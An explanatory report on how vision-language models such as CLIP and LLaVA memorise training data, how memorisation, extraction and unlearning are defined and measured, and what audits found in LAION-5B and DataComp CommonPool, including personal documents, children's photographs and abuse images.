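# Memorisation of private and harmful web data by vision-language models, and the case for unlearning

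## What is a vision-language model, and when has it memorised something?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a machine-learning model trained on images and text together. Some VLMs score how well a picture and a sentence match, while others write answers to questions about a picture. Developers train them on hundreds of millions or billions of captioned pictures, mostly from the web. That material includes private photographs and documents, illegal images, hateful captions, copyrighted work and falsehoods, and a trained model can retain some of it. Researchers say a model has memorised something when it retains information about particular training examples. Machine unlearning is the attempt to change a trained model so that chosen data or knowledge no longer influences it.

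### Image-text pairs

The training examples are image-text pairs, each made up of an image and the caption, title or alt text found beside it. (Alt text is a web page's description of a picture for readers who cannot see it.) The text comes from the web, so nobody has to label the images by hand. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021), which introduced OpenAI's CLIP model, noted that two hand-labelled collections then in common use held about 100,000 training photographs each. Another collection, YFCC100M, had 100 million photographs, but many of the titles were file names generated by a camera. When the researchers kept only the photographs with natural-language text in English, about 15 million remained.

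They therefore gathered 400 million pairs from public sources on the internet. They searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries and kept up to 20,000 pairs for each query. The queries included every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia, and the titles of Wikipedia articles above a certain search volume. Many of those articles are about people, so the dataset probably includes captioned pictures of named individuals.

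### Models that match images and text

A contrastive model such as CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into a vector (a list of numbers), and the model compares the two vectors by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. In training, a batch of N image-caption pairs gives N × N possible combinations, of which only N are true pairs. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768, so each image had one right caption and 32,767 wrong ones.

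Write $s_{ij}$ for the similarity between image i and caption j. The loss for image i, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}$$

The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the true caption among all the captions in the batch. The temperature τ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the probabilities. CLIP also computes the loss in the other direction, from each caption to all the images, and averages the two.

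Take one photograph and three captions, with a temperature of 0.1. The true caption has similarity 0.3 and the two wrong ones have 0.1 each. Dividing by the temperature gives 3, 1 and 1, and the exponentials are 20.1, 2.7 and 2.7. The true caption gets probability 20.1/25.5, or 0.79, and the loss is 0.24. If training raises the true similarity to 0.5, the first exponential becomes 148.4, the probability rises to 0.96 and the loss falls to 0.04. (CLIP adjusts the temperature during training, starting from 0.07. At that value the original similarities would already give 0.90.)

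The similarity may have risen because the encoders became better at recognising swans, or because they changed in a way that fits only this photograph and caption. Both changes lower the loss, so a low loss on a training pair is weak evidence of either.

Finding out which of the two happened is difficult because a contrastive model produces no text or images to inspect. *Déjà vu Memorization in Vision–Language Models* (Jayaraman, Guo and Chaudhuri, 2024) points out that, without a decoder, what the model has learned about its training data has to be tested more indirectly. The same difficulty applies to SigLIP, a close relative of CLIP. SigLIP treats each pairing of an image and a caption as a separate yes-or-no question, whereas CLIP picks the right caption out of the whole batch (Bordes, Pang and colleagues, 2024, *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling*).

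### Models that write answers

Developers usually assemble a generative VLM from parts that already exist. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) gives a compact description. A vision encoder cuts the image x into patches and produces one vector per patch, $V = E(x)$. A projector, which is a small neural network, maps each of these vectors into the space that the language model uses for words, $Z = P(V)$. The language model then receives the projected patches followed by the question, and processes the patches exactly as if they were tokens, the words or pieces of words that it normally works on. It writes its answer one token at a time. During training on questions with known answers, the loss is

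$$-\sum_t \log p(a_t \mid Z, q, a_{<t})$$

where q is the question, $a_t$ is the next token of the correct answer and $a_{<t}$ is the part before it.

One example is LLaVA 1.5, an open model that researchers often use. According to *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), its vision encoder is a CLIP encoder that takes 336 × 336 pixel pictures. Its projector has two layers and turns 1,024 numbers per patch into 4,096, and its language model is Vicuna 1.5 with 7 billion parameters. The patches are 14 pixels wide, so each picture becomes 24 × 24 = 576 vectors. The encoder comes from a contrastive model, so LLaVA may also contain whatever that model memorised about its training images.

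Web data enters at several points. The vision encoder has usually trained on web pairs before anybody attaches it to a language model, and the language model has trained on text, much of it also from the web. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, give the example of a language model with 8 billion parameters that trained on 15 trillion tokens. Further image data follows once the parts are joined. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) sets out the schedule for Alibaba's family of open models, whose vision encoder starts from SigLIP-2:

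| Stage | Parts trained | Tokens | Main material |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Projector only | 67 billion | Image-caption pairs, visual knowledge, text in images |
| 1 | All | About 1 trillion | Adds web-style documents that mix images and text, visual questions, some video; also plain text |
| 2 | All | About 1 trillion | More plain text, video and agent tasks |
| 3 | All | 100 billion | Long videos and long documents |

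The captioned images came from the web, and the developers took the mixed documents from recent Chinese and English websites. They also collected 3 million PDF files from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They excluded categories of mixed documents that they judged harmful or of low value, giving advertisements, promotional content and clickbait as examples. Another model rewrote the image captions in fuller, more fluent language, but the new captions could still contain names because the model worked from the original text beside each picture.

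Other training recipes differ more in scale than in method. LLaVA's projector stage uses 558,000 image-text pairs filtered from three web collections, with machine-written captions. *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes four stages much like Qwen's, in which the model trains on captions and mixed documents from the projector stage onwards.

Because of this layered training, what a generative VLM has learned about a person may come from several stages. If it is shown a face and gives a name and a home town, the link from face to name may come from the encoder's training or from the joint training, and the link from name to town may come from text that had no picture beside it. Lin, Jia and colleagues (2026) similarly note in *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* that, after an attempt at removal, a model may stop naming somebody when asked directly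 while visual or textual associations remain in other components.

### Memorisation and the black swan

A correct answer about a training example does not prove memorisation, since a model may get there by general knowledge. The usual definition asks a counterfactual question: does the model behave differently on this example because it trained on it? Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, quote the version that Vitaly Feldman published in 2020. For an example with input $x_i$ and label $y_i$ in a dataset D, with training algorithm A, the memorisation score is

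$$\mathrm{mem}(i) = \Pr_{f \sim A(D)}[f(x_i) = y_i] - \Pr_{f \sim A(D \setminus \{x_i\})}[f(x_i) = y_i]$$

The first term is the probability that a model trained on all the data gives the example its recorded label. The second is the same probability for a model trained on everything except that example. Both are probabilities because training involves randomness, so two runs on the same data give slightly different models.

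Their example is a photograph of a cat labelled "chair". A model trained on it can learn to answer "chair", while a model trained without it will almost certainly answer "cat", so the score is close to 1. For an ordinary cat photograph with the right label, both models answer "cat" and the score is near 0, however confident the answer.

*Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) extended the definition beyond labels to any measure of performance on an example. For an image-text pair in a contrastive model, a natural measure is the similarity of the two vectors. In the worked example above, the true pair had a similarity of 0.5. If a comparable model trained without that pair also gives 0.5, the pair was easy to match. If it gives 0.3, the difference of 0.2 is a sign of memorisation. *Captured by Captions* (Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2025) bases CLIPMem, its memorisation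 score for CLIP, on a difference of this kind, because a high similarity alone is little evidence of memorisation.

The comparable model is called the reference model. Ideally, one would train many models with the example and many without it, but that takes a lot of compute. *TRAP* (2026) describes a compromise that needs less, training two models with the same recipe, each on a different half of the data. This comparison is right on average, but a single pair of models gives a noisy estimate because chance affects both the split and the training.

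*Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?* (Meehan, Bordes and colleagues, 2023), a study of image-only models, gives the standard illustration of what a reference model is for. The researchers took a training photograph of a black swan on water, cut out a piece that showed only water, and fed it to a model that had trained on the whole photograph. The resulting vector held enough information to recover the swan. When they did the same with a photograph outside the training set, the vector indicated only some kind of waterbird.

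A model can learn to associate water with waterbirds through correlation alone. If every photograph of water in a collection contained a black swan, any model trained on the collection would infer a black swan from water without having memorised any particular picture. Meehan and colleagues therefore call an association in a training image correlation if other models, trained on similar data without that image, would probably make it too. Otherwise they call it memorisation. Slides by Kokhlikyan, Jayaraman and colleagues, in *Measuring Déjà vu Memorization Efficiently*, show an example of each. For one photograph, the model trained on it answered "black swan" and the reference model, trained without it, answered "water snake", which points to memorisation. For another, both models named the same species of spider, which indicates correlation.

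The distinction becomes a privacy question when the photographs show people instead of swans. Meehan and colleagues give the example of a model that links someone's face to the activity or place in a photograph. A model can guess from correlation alone that a person in a white coat works in a hospital, but if it identifies the particular hospital when a reference model cannot, that is evidence that it retained something about that person's picture. Jayaraman and colleagues extended the idea to VLMs by testing whether a caption leads the model to objects that were in the training image but not mentioned in the caption.

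The definition can miss material that occurs many times, because it measures the effect of removing only one example. If the same portrait appears on fifty web pages, leaving out one copy will change the model very little, even though the model may have memorised the portrait. For a person who wants to be forgotten, the sensible comparison is with a model trained on none of the copies.

Morris and colleagues proposed another measure, which needs no retraining of the model under study and is therefore practical for a released model whose training nobody outside the company can repeat. It counts how many fewer bits the trained model needs to encode an example than a reference model does. If the reference model gives a text a probability of $2^{-40}$ and the trained model gives it $2^{-10}$, the trained model has memorised 30 bits about it. The result depends on the reference model. In their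 experiments on real text, this was a larger model trained on a wider collection that included the same data, so the comparison is looser than one with a model trained without the example.

### Extraction and membership inference

Memorisation is a property of a model, whereas extraction and membership inference are attacks on it. Either attack can succeed where the other fails.

Extraction means recovering specific training information by querying the model. Most research on it has used language models, where the usual test is to give the model the beginning of a training passage and check whether it produces the rest. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) call this completion, and use "extraction" only when the passage has also been verified to be in the training data. This check is needed because a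 model can complete a passage even if the exact text was not in its training data. They trained language models, collected 50-token passages that the models could complete word for word from the first 25 tokens, deleted every exact copy from the data, and trained again from scratch. The new models still completed about 40% of the passages. Some of these had near-duplicates or overlapping fragments left in the data, and others followed simple patterns, such as counting. With a stricter filter that also deleted approximate matches, the models still completed about 1%.

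A model can reproduce a passage from its training data without having memorised it. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model that correctly answers "What is 2 to the power of 100?" because it can do the arithmetic. In their experiments with large datasets free of duplicates, models completed training passages and unseen passages at nearly the same rate, so generalisation accounted for all the successes. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) argues instead that extraction demonstrates memorisation by definition. I don't think the two positions are far apart for long, unusual passages, which are very hard to produce from general knowledge. But a VLM asked to name the city in a photograph has one chance in a few of guessing correctly, so testing for memorisation with such short answers requires a reference model.

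Membership inference means determining whether a given example was in the training data. A simple method computes the model's loss on the example and classifies it as a training example if the loss is below a threshold. This recovers no content, because whoever runs it must already have the example, but it can still expose private information. If a training set contains only photographs of patients with a certain illness, knowing that someone's photograph was in it reveals their diagnosis.

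Membership inference can succeed even when extraction fails. In some of the models that Morris and colleagues trained, membership inference scored 0.97 (0.5 is chance), while the extraction rate was 0. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) also found that successful membership inference on an example does not necessarily mean the model is more likely to generate it. A failed membership test gives little reassurance either. The scaling law that Morris and colleagues fitted predicts near-chance results for the average example in a modern language model, because the training sets are so large, but an average hides the results for unusual records.

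### Exact and approximate unlearning

Removing material from a trained model starts with dividing the data into two sets. The forget set contains the examples whose influence should be removed. The retain set contains the examples on which the model should keep its performance, and in the formal definitions it is all the rest of the training data.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026) give the formal definitions in *Position*. Exact unlearning requires the procedure to produce the same distribution of models as training from scratch on the retain set alone. The definition compares distributions because no two training runs give quite the same model. Retraining from scratch trivially meets the requirement, but for a model the size of Qwen3-VL it means repeating training on about two trillion tokens, possibly to remove a single photograph.

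Approximate unlearning starts from the trained model and asks for a result close enough to the retrained one. One common way to state "close enough" borrows from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much a computation reveals about any one person's data. For every set S of possible models,

$$\Pr[\text{retrained} \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[\text{unlearned} \in S] + \delta$$

and the same must hold with the two swapped. If ε and δ are both zero, the unlearning is exact. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, no outcome can be more than about 11% likelier under one procedure than under the other. Yoon and colleagues stress that other measures of distance are acceptable, including ones that compare only the models' behaviour, as long as the yardstick remains the retrained model.

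This definition closely fits the counterfactual account of memorisation. Unlearning in this sense removes what the model knows only because it trained on the forget set, and leaves what it would have known anyway. Triantafillou and colleagues conclude that a successfully unlearned model may still answer correctly about forgotten examples. In their illustration, the training data are simple shapes and the forget set holds two circles and a star. A model retrained without these three still recognises the circles, because plenty of other circles remain, but fails on the star.

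Removing the influence of specific training examples is the right goal for one person's photograph. It achieves almost nothing against a hateful association spread over thousands of captions, unless the forget set includes all of them. Triantafillou and colleagues therefore call the removal of specific examples "untraining" and keep "unlearning" for the removal of a whole concept or behaviour, judged against a model that never trained on any instance of it. Yoon and colleagues want nearly the opposite usage, with "machine unlearning" reserved for a precisely specified forget set. Most of the literature uses "unlearning" for both. The standard of comparison matters more than the term, and for concepts that standard is hard to build because nobody can list every instance in a web-sized collection.

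Both papers would distinguish unlearning from suppression, which stops a model from stating something while the information stays in its parameters. Training a model to refuse a question is one form of suppression. A refusal can look like perfect forgetting in a test that only checks for the old answer, even though a model retrained without the data might have made a reasonable guess.

### What counts as undesirable

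Arguments for removal concern five kinds of material, which call for different forget sets. Private material is information about identifiable people, such as family photographs, identity documents or a caption that gives a name and address. Illegal material is content the law forbids people to hold or distribute, above all images of child sexual abuse. Copyrighted material includes photographs, illustrations and book pages used without the owner's permission. In these three cases, one can in principle identify the offending records, though finding every copy is difficult.

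Hateful material is often more diffuse. A single caption with a slur is a record like any other, but the harm may come from an association between a group of people and an insult that the model learned from many captions. Deleting any one of those captions would not change the association.

False material includes pictures captioned with the wrong name or a false accusation. Wang and colleagues found that the CLIP models they trained memorised wrongly captioned pairs more than any others. This is probably because, as with the cat labelled "chair", nothing else in the data supports the false caption, so a model can only fit it by retaining that particular pair.

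## What private and harmful material do web image-text datasets contain?

Most of what the public knows about this material comes from two open datasets. The German non-profit LAION released LAION-5B, with 5.85 billion image-text pairs, in 2022. Researchers from several universities and companies released DataComp CommonPool, with 12.8 billion pairs, in 2023. Developers have trained contrastive models on parts of both, and image generators such as Stable Diffusion on parts of LAION-5B. Anyone could download the datasets, so outsiders could search them, and they found passports, credit cards, photographs of small children with their full names, and images of child sexual abuse.

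### From web crawl to list of links

Both datasets start from Common Crawl, whose monthly snapshots each covered about 3 billion web pages in 2022. In *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) describe extracting image links with alt text from each page's code. They downloaded the images and dropped pairs with fewer than five characters of text or less than 5 kilobytes of image data. They then used CLIP to compute the cosine similarity between each image and its text, and deleted English pairs that scored below 0.28 and pairs in other languages that scored below 0.26. Of about 50 billion images, just under 6 billion remained.

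This similarity filter tests only whether the text fits the picture. It removes a photograph of a shoe captioned "click here" but keeps a photograph of a passport captioned "my new passport".

The two datasets differ in the next step, the safety filter. Schuhmann and colleagues tried to remove illegal images, again with CLIP, but deliberately kept pornographic and offensive ones. They scored each pair for how likely it was to be explicit and let users decide what to exclude. This score classed about 3% of the images as explicit. They also advised against using the dataset in deployed products without careful checks.

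In *DataComp*, Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) removed such material from CommonPool. They began with 88 billion distinct link-text pairs, tried to download about 40 billion of the images and obtained 16.8 billion. One classifier for captions and another for images flagged about 19% of these pairs, which left 13.6 billion. After deleting images that closely resembled those in standard tests, they drew 12.8 billion pairs at random. They applied no similarity filter, because CommonPool is for a research competition in which participants choose their own subsets. The team's own best subset, DataComp-1B, has 1.4 billion pairs.

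The curators publish a table of links, captions and scores, without the images. Users run a script that downloads each image from the website hosting it. CommonPool's table also records the position of every face that a detector found, and the script blurs those faces unless the user turns blurring off.

### Documents, résumés and faces

*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson et al., 2025) audited a random 0.1% of CommonPool, 12.8 million image-text pairs downloaded in April 2025 with the default settings. The researchers used software to read the text inside the images, then ran Presidio, a Microsoft tool that flags names, addresses and identity numbers, on that text and the captions. They also searched for keywords. Presidio made many mistakes, such as taking random digits for account numbers, so the researchers inspected the flagged images themselves and counted only what they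 could confirm.

They found credit cards with the holder's name and security code, driving licences, passports, social security numbers and birth certificates. One social security number was in a military document uploaded by a social media account in the same person's name. CommonPool linked to a second copy on an image-hosting site, so deleting the original post would not have removed the document from the dataset. Another 142 pairs connected someone's full name with their religion, race or sexual orientation. Several of these came from news articles whose subjects had probably agreed to be named.

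Some of the private information was in the image files' metadata. Cameras can store the time, place and owner's name there, and CommonPool's download script extracts these details. About 102,000 files in the sample had location tags. The researchers examined 5,000 of these files, and 28.6% contained a precise latitude and longitude.

The audit counted résumés most carefully. Keyword searches found 3,770 possible résumés, of which 3,634 could still be downloaded. The researchers discarded everything illegible or obviously fictitious, leaving 805. They then looked for each person online and kept a résumé only if a public profile or news article with the same name shared at least three details with it, such as job title, city and graduation year. This left 168, of which 112 gave a postal address. Some of the résumés disclosed a disability, a criminal record or the birth dates of the applicant's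 children.

The sample is a thousandth of the dataset, so its 168 résumé images give an estimate of 168,000 for the whole. A different random sample would have given a somewhat different count. For rare items scattered at random, the standard deviation of the count is roughly its square root, here $\sqrt{168} \approx 13$. Two standard deviations either way gives 142 to 194 images in the sample, or 142,000 to 194,000 in the whole dataset, approximately the usual 95% interval. Hong and colleagues report a wider interval of 136,000 to 200,000, about 2.5 standard deviations either way. They widened it because they made several such estimates, and the more intervals one calculates, the more likely it is that at least one misses the true value.

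The interval accounts only for sampling error. The true number would be higher than the estimate for two other reasons: keyword searches in English miss most résumés in other languages, and many of the 637 résumés that the researchers could not match to a profile may belong to real people with little presence online. However, the estimate counts images, not people, and 20 of the 168 résumés were duplicated across hosting sites.

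To look for missed faces, the researchers ran a second detector, Amazon's Rekognition, on 100,000 random pairs. It found faces in 1,445 pictures where CommonPool's detector had found none. The researchers checked these by eye and found that 854 showed real people, 357 were drawings and the rest were errors. Scaling up in the same way gives an estimate of 100 to 119 million pictures of people whose faces the script leaves unblurred. Most of the missed faces were under 400 square pixels and probably hard to recognise, but 52 of the 854 pictures came with a name and 48 showed a child.

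### Children's photographs

Hong and colleagues also found children's passports and birth certificates, and a photograph of a child unconscious in a hospital bed, captioned with the child's full name and medical condition. Human Rights Watch (2024) had found similar photographs in LAION-5B a year earlier. Its investigators reviewed fewer than 0.0001% of the entries (under 5,850) and identified 170 photographs of children from at least ten Brazilian states. One shows a two-year-old touching her newborn sister's fingers, and its caption and metadata gave both girls' names and the exact location of the hospital.

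A month later, Human Rights Watch (2024) reported 190 photographs from all of Australia's states and territories. One caption gave the full names and ages of two boys and the name of their preschool in Perth, and the investigators found no information about the boys elsewhere on the internet. By September the count was 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children, according to Human Rights Watch's *720 Australian and Brazilian Children Better Protected from AI Misuse* (2024).

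These figures show that such photographs were in the dataset, but they can't be used to estimate how many it contained overall. The investigators were looking for children from particular countries, and nothing suggests that they sampled entries at random, as Hong and colleagues did. LAION also disputed part of the evidence. It could confirm private information in only some of the 399 links that Human Rights Watch had sent by the end of May 2024, though it removed every link that matched.

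### Child sexual abuse material

In most countries, searching for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is a crime, so researchers cannot audit a dataset for it by looking through the images. Working for the Stanford Internet Observatory, Thiel (2023) searched LAION-5B without viewing any such material, as described in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*. The main tool was PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares an image's perceptual hash with those of known abuse images. A perceptual hash is a short fingerprint that stays nearly the same when the image is resized or compressed.

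Thiel explained the procedure to Hendrix (2023) in the interview *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. The team began with the entries that LAION's own classifier had scored as most explicit and sent their links to PhotoDNA. Staff at the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, who may legally view such images, checked the matches. The team then searched for other entries with CLIP vectors similar to those of the confirmed ones, which gave hundreds of thousands of new candidates to send to PhotoDNA. PhotoDNA finds only images already on a list. To find new ones, the team ran a classifier from the child-safety organisation Thorn on the remaining candidates and passed the highest-scoring links to the Canadian centre. Finally, it compared the exact file fingerprints in LAION's table with a list from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

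The search produced 3,226 suspected images, of which outside experts validated 1,008, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. About 30% of the links the team checked were already dead. If dead and live links had contained abuse images at the same rate, the original total would have been about 1.4 times (1/0.7) what the team found. Thiel thought abuse images vanish from the web faster than other pictures, and guessed that the original total was two to five times what the team found.

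LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023, as news of the report came out, and published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. LAION (2024) says it compared its table with more than 16 million fingerprints from the Canadian centre and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, and with another list from Thiel. It found 2,236 matches, including the 1,008 validated ones, and deleted them. LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound, since many of the links were probably dead, and says it refutes claims of many thousands.

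That conclusion is too strong. LAION matched exact fingerprints, which change completely if a single pixel changes, so it could not detect a resized copy of a known image. It also could not detect abuse images that no organisation had listed yet. The 2,236 figure is an upper bound on live links to exact copies of listed images. The number of other abuse images in the dataset is unknown, and Thiel's guess of two to five times is based only on his experience.

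If LAION had deleted only the links to abuse images, anyone could have identified those links by comparing the old table with the new one. LAION therefore removed many other entries at the same time, which makes the few thousand dangerous links hard to find. One version of Re-LAION-5B omits about 65 million pairs with high explicitness scores and suspicious keywords, and a stricter one omits about 176 million.

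### Hateful and pornographic material

The first warnings about LAION's data concerned pornography and insults. LAION-400M, a smaller predecessor from 2021 with 414 million pairs, had a public search page where users noticed that harmless queries brought up explicit and violent pictures. In *Multimodal datasets*, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) audited the dataset through this page and documented pornography and demeaning stereotypes in the results. Such searches show what is present but not how common it is, because a search engine returns the closest matches rather than a random sample.

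Two further audits by Birhane and co-authors, *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) and *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023), examined LAION-400M and the 2.3 billion English pairs in LAION-5B. Hateful content is hard to measure because it can be in the picture, the caption or only the combination, as when an ordinary portrait has a slur for a caption. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), a study of how CLIP filters its training data, reports that the audits found significant rates of hateful content, explicit images, stereotypes and racial slurs in both datasets. It also recounts Birhane's argument that the similarity filter can worsen the problem. If CLIP has learned to associate a group with an insult, an insulting caption may score as a good match while a respectful one falls below the threshold.

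The best available rates of harmful captions come from Gadre and colleagues, who published them when they set up CommonPool's caption filter. On a million captions from Common Crawl, the classifier flagged 3.6% as toxic, 1.4% as insults, 1.0% as sexually explicit and 0.3% as attacks on somebody's identity. At that last rate, it would have flagged about 50 million of the 16.8 billion downloaded pairs as identity attacks. Many of the flags are false alarms because the classifier was deliberately set to be sensitive. The curators removed everything flagged, but they noticed that some explicit captions still got through and that the classifier had trouble with acronyms, innuendo and languages other than English.

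The English part of LAION-5B also contains about 700 million duplicates, nearly 30% of its pairs. This is important for memorisation because a model trains on a repeated picture many times. CommonPool's curators removed repeated combinations of link and text but did not compare images at that stage, so the same photograph on two websites counted as two entries.

### Why filters miss items

Even a filter that fails on only one pair in a thousand would fail on 12.8 million pairs in CommonPool. The actual tools are less accurate. The classifier for explicit images was right on 97.4% of its test pictures. In a check of 3,293 images, the face detector found all the clearly visible faces in 90.5% of the pictures that had any. Rekognition found faces in about 19% of Hong and colleagues' sample, which suggests that roughly 2.4 billion pictures in the dataset have faces. If the detector fails on 9.5%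 of those, more than 200 million pictures have at least one unblurred face. The audit's estimate of 100 to 119 million is lower mainly because it counts only pictures in which the detector found no face at all, and because Rekognition misses some faces too.

A second problem is that each filter covers only its own category, which better classifiers would not fix. A photographed passport is not obscene and its caption is not toxic, so it passes both of CommonPool's safety filters. The curators ran no tool to find identity numbers or addresses. Blurring faces also leaves people's names in the captions. Gadre and colleagues found that models trained on blurred pictures could still guess race and gender far better than chance. They thought the models might be using clues outside the face, or learning from faces the detector had missed.

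Much private text is also inside the pictures, where a filter that reads only captions cannot find it. Hong and colleagues ran Presidio on both, and for names and addresses the pictures gave several times as many hits:

| Type of information | Pairs flagged from the caption | Pairs flagged from text in the image |
|---|---|---|
| Name | 1.3 million | 3.3 million |
| Address | 370,000 | 1.4 million |
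| Email address | 16,000 | 3,000 |
| Medical information | 8,900 | 8,200 |
| Government identity number | 4,100 | 2,800 |

Many of these flags were wrong, so the table shows where the information is more reliably than how much of it there is. The errors are also why nobody simply deletes everything flagged, since that would remove millions of harmless pictures with shop signs, book covers and the names of celebrities. The alternative is to check each flagged picture by eye, which took Hong and colleagues considerable effort for a thousandth of the dataset.

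The abuse images in LAION-5B got through for other reasons. Thiel criticised the filter for illegal content because it relied on keywords such as "underaged", a legal concept that an image model has hardly learned. LAION could have compared the images with lists of known abuse material while assembling the dataset. Its classifier for explicit images worked well on this material, giving scores above 0.95 out of 1 to nearly all the matches that LAION later found. These images stayed in the dataset because the curators had chosen to tag explicit images rather than remove them. Thiel pointed out that the developers of the first Stable Diffusion models then trained on the tagged images too.

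### Copies and trained models

When LAION (2023) announced its safety review, it stressed that its datasets contain only links, not images. This limits the effect of withdrawing a dataset, which stops new downloads but leaves existing copies of the links and the images people have already saved. By the time of the 2025 audit, users had downloaded the DataComp datasets 2.2 million times. LAION asked everyone with a copy of LAION-5B to delete or clean it, but could not check who did. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* notes that an open dataset is hard to clean when no central authority hosts the actual data.

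Removing a picture from the original website has an equally limited effect. By April 2025, 21.4% of the links in Hong and colleagues' sample no longer worked, about a fifth of them because the website refused access. One site that accounted for 0.4% of CommonPool's pairs (about 50 million) now showed a login page. People who download the dataset today will not get these pictures, but earlier users have them, and the captions are still in the table. LAION has nevertheless argued that the hosting website is the right place to act. When someone found their medical records in LAION-5B, a member of LAION said the website was responsible, and LAION gave Human Rights Watch a similar reply about the children's photographs.

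A trained model no longer uses its dataset, so cleaning the dataset does not change the model. Human Rights Watch concluded that models trained on the earlier version "cannot forget the now removed images". Thiel told Hendrix that most of the harm was in the models, and that there were probably thousands derived from Stable Diffusion 1.5 alone. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, an older version of Stable Diffusion that the Stanford report had called the most popular for explicit imagery stayed easily available for eight months after the report. Runway took it down in the same week that LAION published its cleaned dataset, but people who had already downloaded the model could keep using it.

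### From the dataset to the model

A model does not necessarily retain every picture in its training data. It may process a résumé once among billions of pictures and retain nothing specific to it. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that personal information in training data cannot necessarily be extracted. Thiel was similarly cautious about the effect of the abuse images. A model can combine what it has learned about children with what it has learned about sex without ever having seen an abuse image, although Thiel considered it likely that the real ones had some influence, particularly those that occurred repeatedly. LAION denied that models trained on its data could reproduce personal data verbatim, a claim that counting links in the dataset cannot confirm or refute.

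A picture in CommonPool may not have been used to train a given model, because developers usually train on a filtered subset. One such subset, DataComp-1B, keeps only about 11% of the pool. If its filter keeps résumés at the same rate as other images, it contains about 18,000 of the estimated 168,000 in CommonPool. The true number could be much higher or lower, because the filter selects pairs whose captions fit their pictures, and nobody has counted the résumés that pass.

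Outsiders cannot examine the training data of the leading commercial models. OpenAI released the first CLIP models but not the 400 million pairs behind them, and LAION lists GPT, Claude and Gemini among the models whose developers do not disclose their training data. Thiel suspected that other generative models have the same problem to varying degrees. This is plausible because web crawls are a common source, but a company may have filtered its data much better than LAION did, or worse. Without the data, outsiders can examine only the model itself.

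## How is memorisation measured in models that only match images and text?

A contrastive model such as CLIP outputs only vectors, so researchers cannot ask it what was in a training photograph. Instead, they measure memorisation in two ways. One is to search a separate collection of photographs using the caption from a training pair, then check whether the results contain things that were in the original picture but not in the caption. The other is to measure how closely the image and caption match in the model's own vectors. Both methods compare the result with that of a reference model.

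### The two-model déjà vu test

Meehan and colleagues worked out the search method for image-only models. In the black swan example, they looked up the photographs in a public collection whose vectors were closest to that of the patch of water, and checked what these showed. Jayaraman and colleagues adapted the method to image-text pairs, with the caption in place of the patch of water. Their test has five steps:

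1. Draw two sets of pairs at random, A and B, with no overlap. Train one model on each with the same recipe. The model trained on A is the target and the model trained on B is the reference.
2. Take a public set of photographs that overlaps with neither, and compute both models' vectors for every photograph in it.
3. Pick a pair from A and compute both models' vectors for its caption.
4. For each model, find the public photographs whose vectors are closest to the caption's vector.
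5. List the objects in these photographs and compare them with the objects in the original picture.

The search can work because training moves the caption's vector towards the image's vector, which also encodes details the caption leaves out. If the caption is "lunch by the pool" and the photograph also shows a straw hat and a pineapple, the caption's vector may end up close to the vectors of other photographs with hats and pineapples. The reference model was not trained on this pair, so it can only return photographs of things that usually go with lunch and pools.

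The last step compares the target and reference models on precision and recall. Precision is the share of the objects in the retrieved photographs that were also in the original. Recall is the share of the original's objects that appear in the retrieved photographs. Suppose the original has 20 objects and the target model's results contain 30, of which 15 were also in the original. Precision is 15/30, or 0.5, and recall is 15/20, or 0.75. If the reference model's results also contain 30 objects but only 6 were in the original, its precision is 0.2 and its recall is 0.3. The gaps between the two models, 0.3 in precision and 0.45 in recall, are the evidence of memorisation.

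Jayaraman and colleagues listed the objects with Detic, an open-source detector that covers about 21,000 kinds of object. It often mislabels a polar bear as a jaguarundi, a small wild cat. Such errors should mostly cancel out, since the detector makes them equally for both models' results.

Duplicates are a more serious problem, because they can distort the result in either direction. If the public set contains a copy of the training photograph, the search may find that copy, and the test overstates memorisation. If A and B both contain copies, the reference model has also trained on the picture, and the test understates memorisation. The researchers therefore removed duplicates first, which left 220 million pairs from a filtered version of LAION's data, and 103 million of the 239 million pairs in a licensed collection from the stock-photo company Shutterstock. The measurements are less distorted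 as a result, but they exclude the repeated pictures that a model trained on raw web data would process most often.

### From single pairs to a whole model

To summarise a whole training set, Jayaraman and colleagues count how often each model does better. The population precision gap is

$$\mathrm{PPG} = \frac{\#\{z \in A : \mathrm{prec}(z, f_A) > \mathrm{prec}(z, f_B)\} - \#\{z \in A : \mathrm{prec}(z, f_A) < \mathrm{prec}(z, f_B)\}}{|A|}$$

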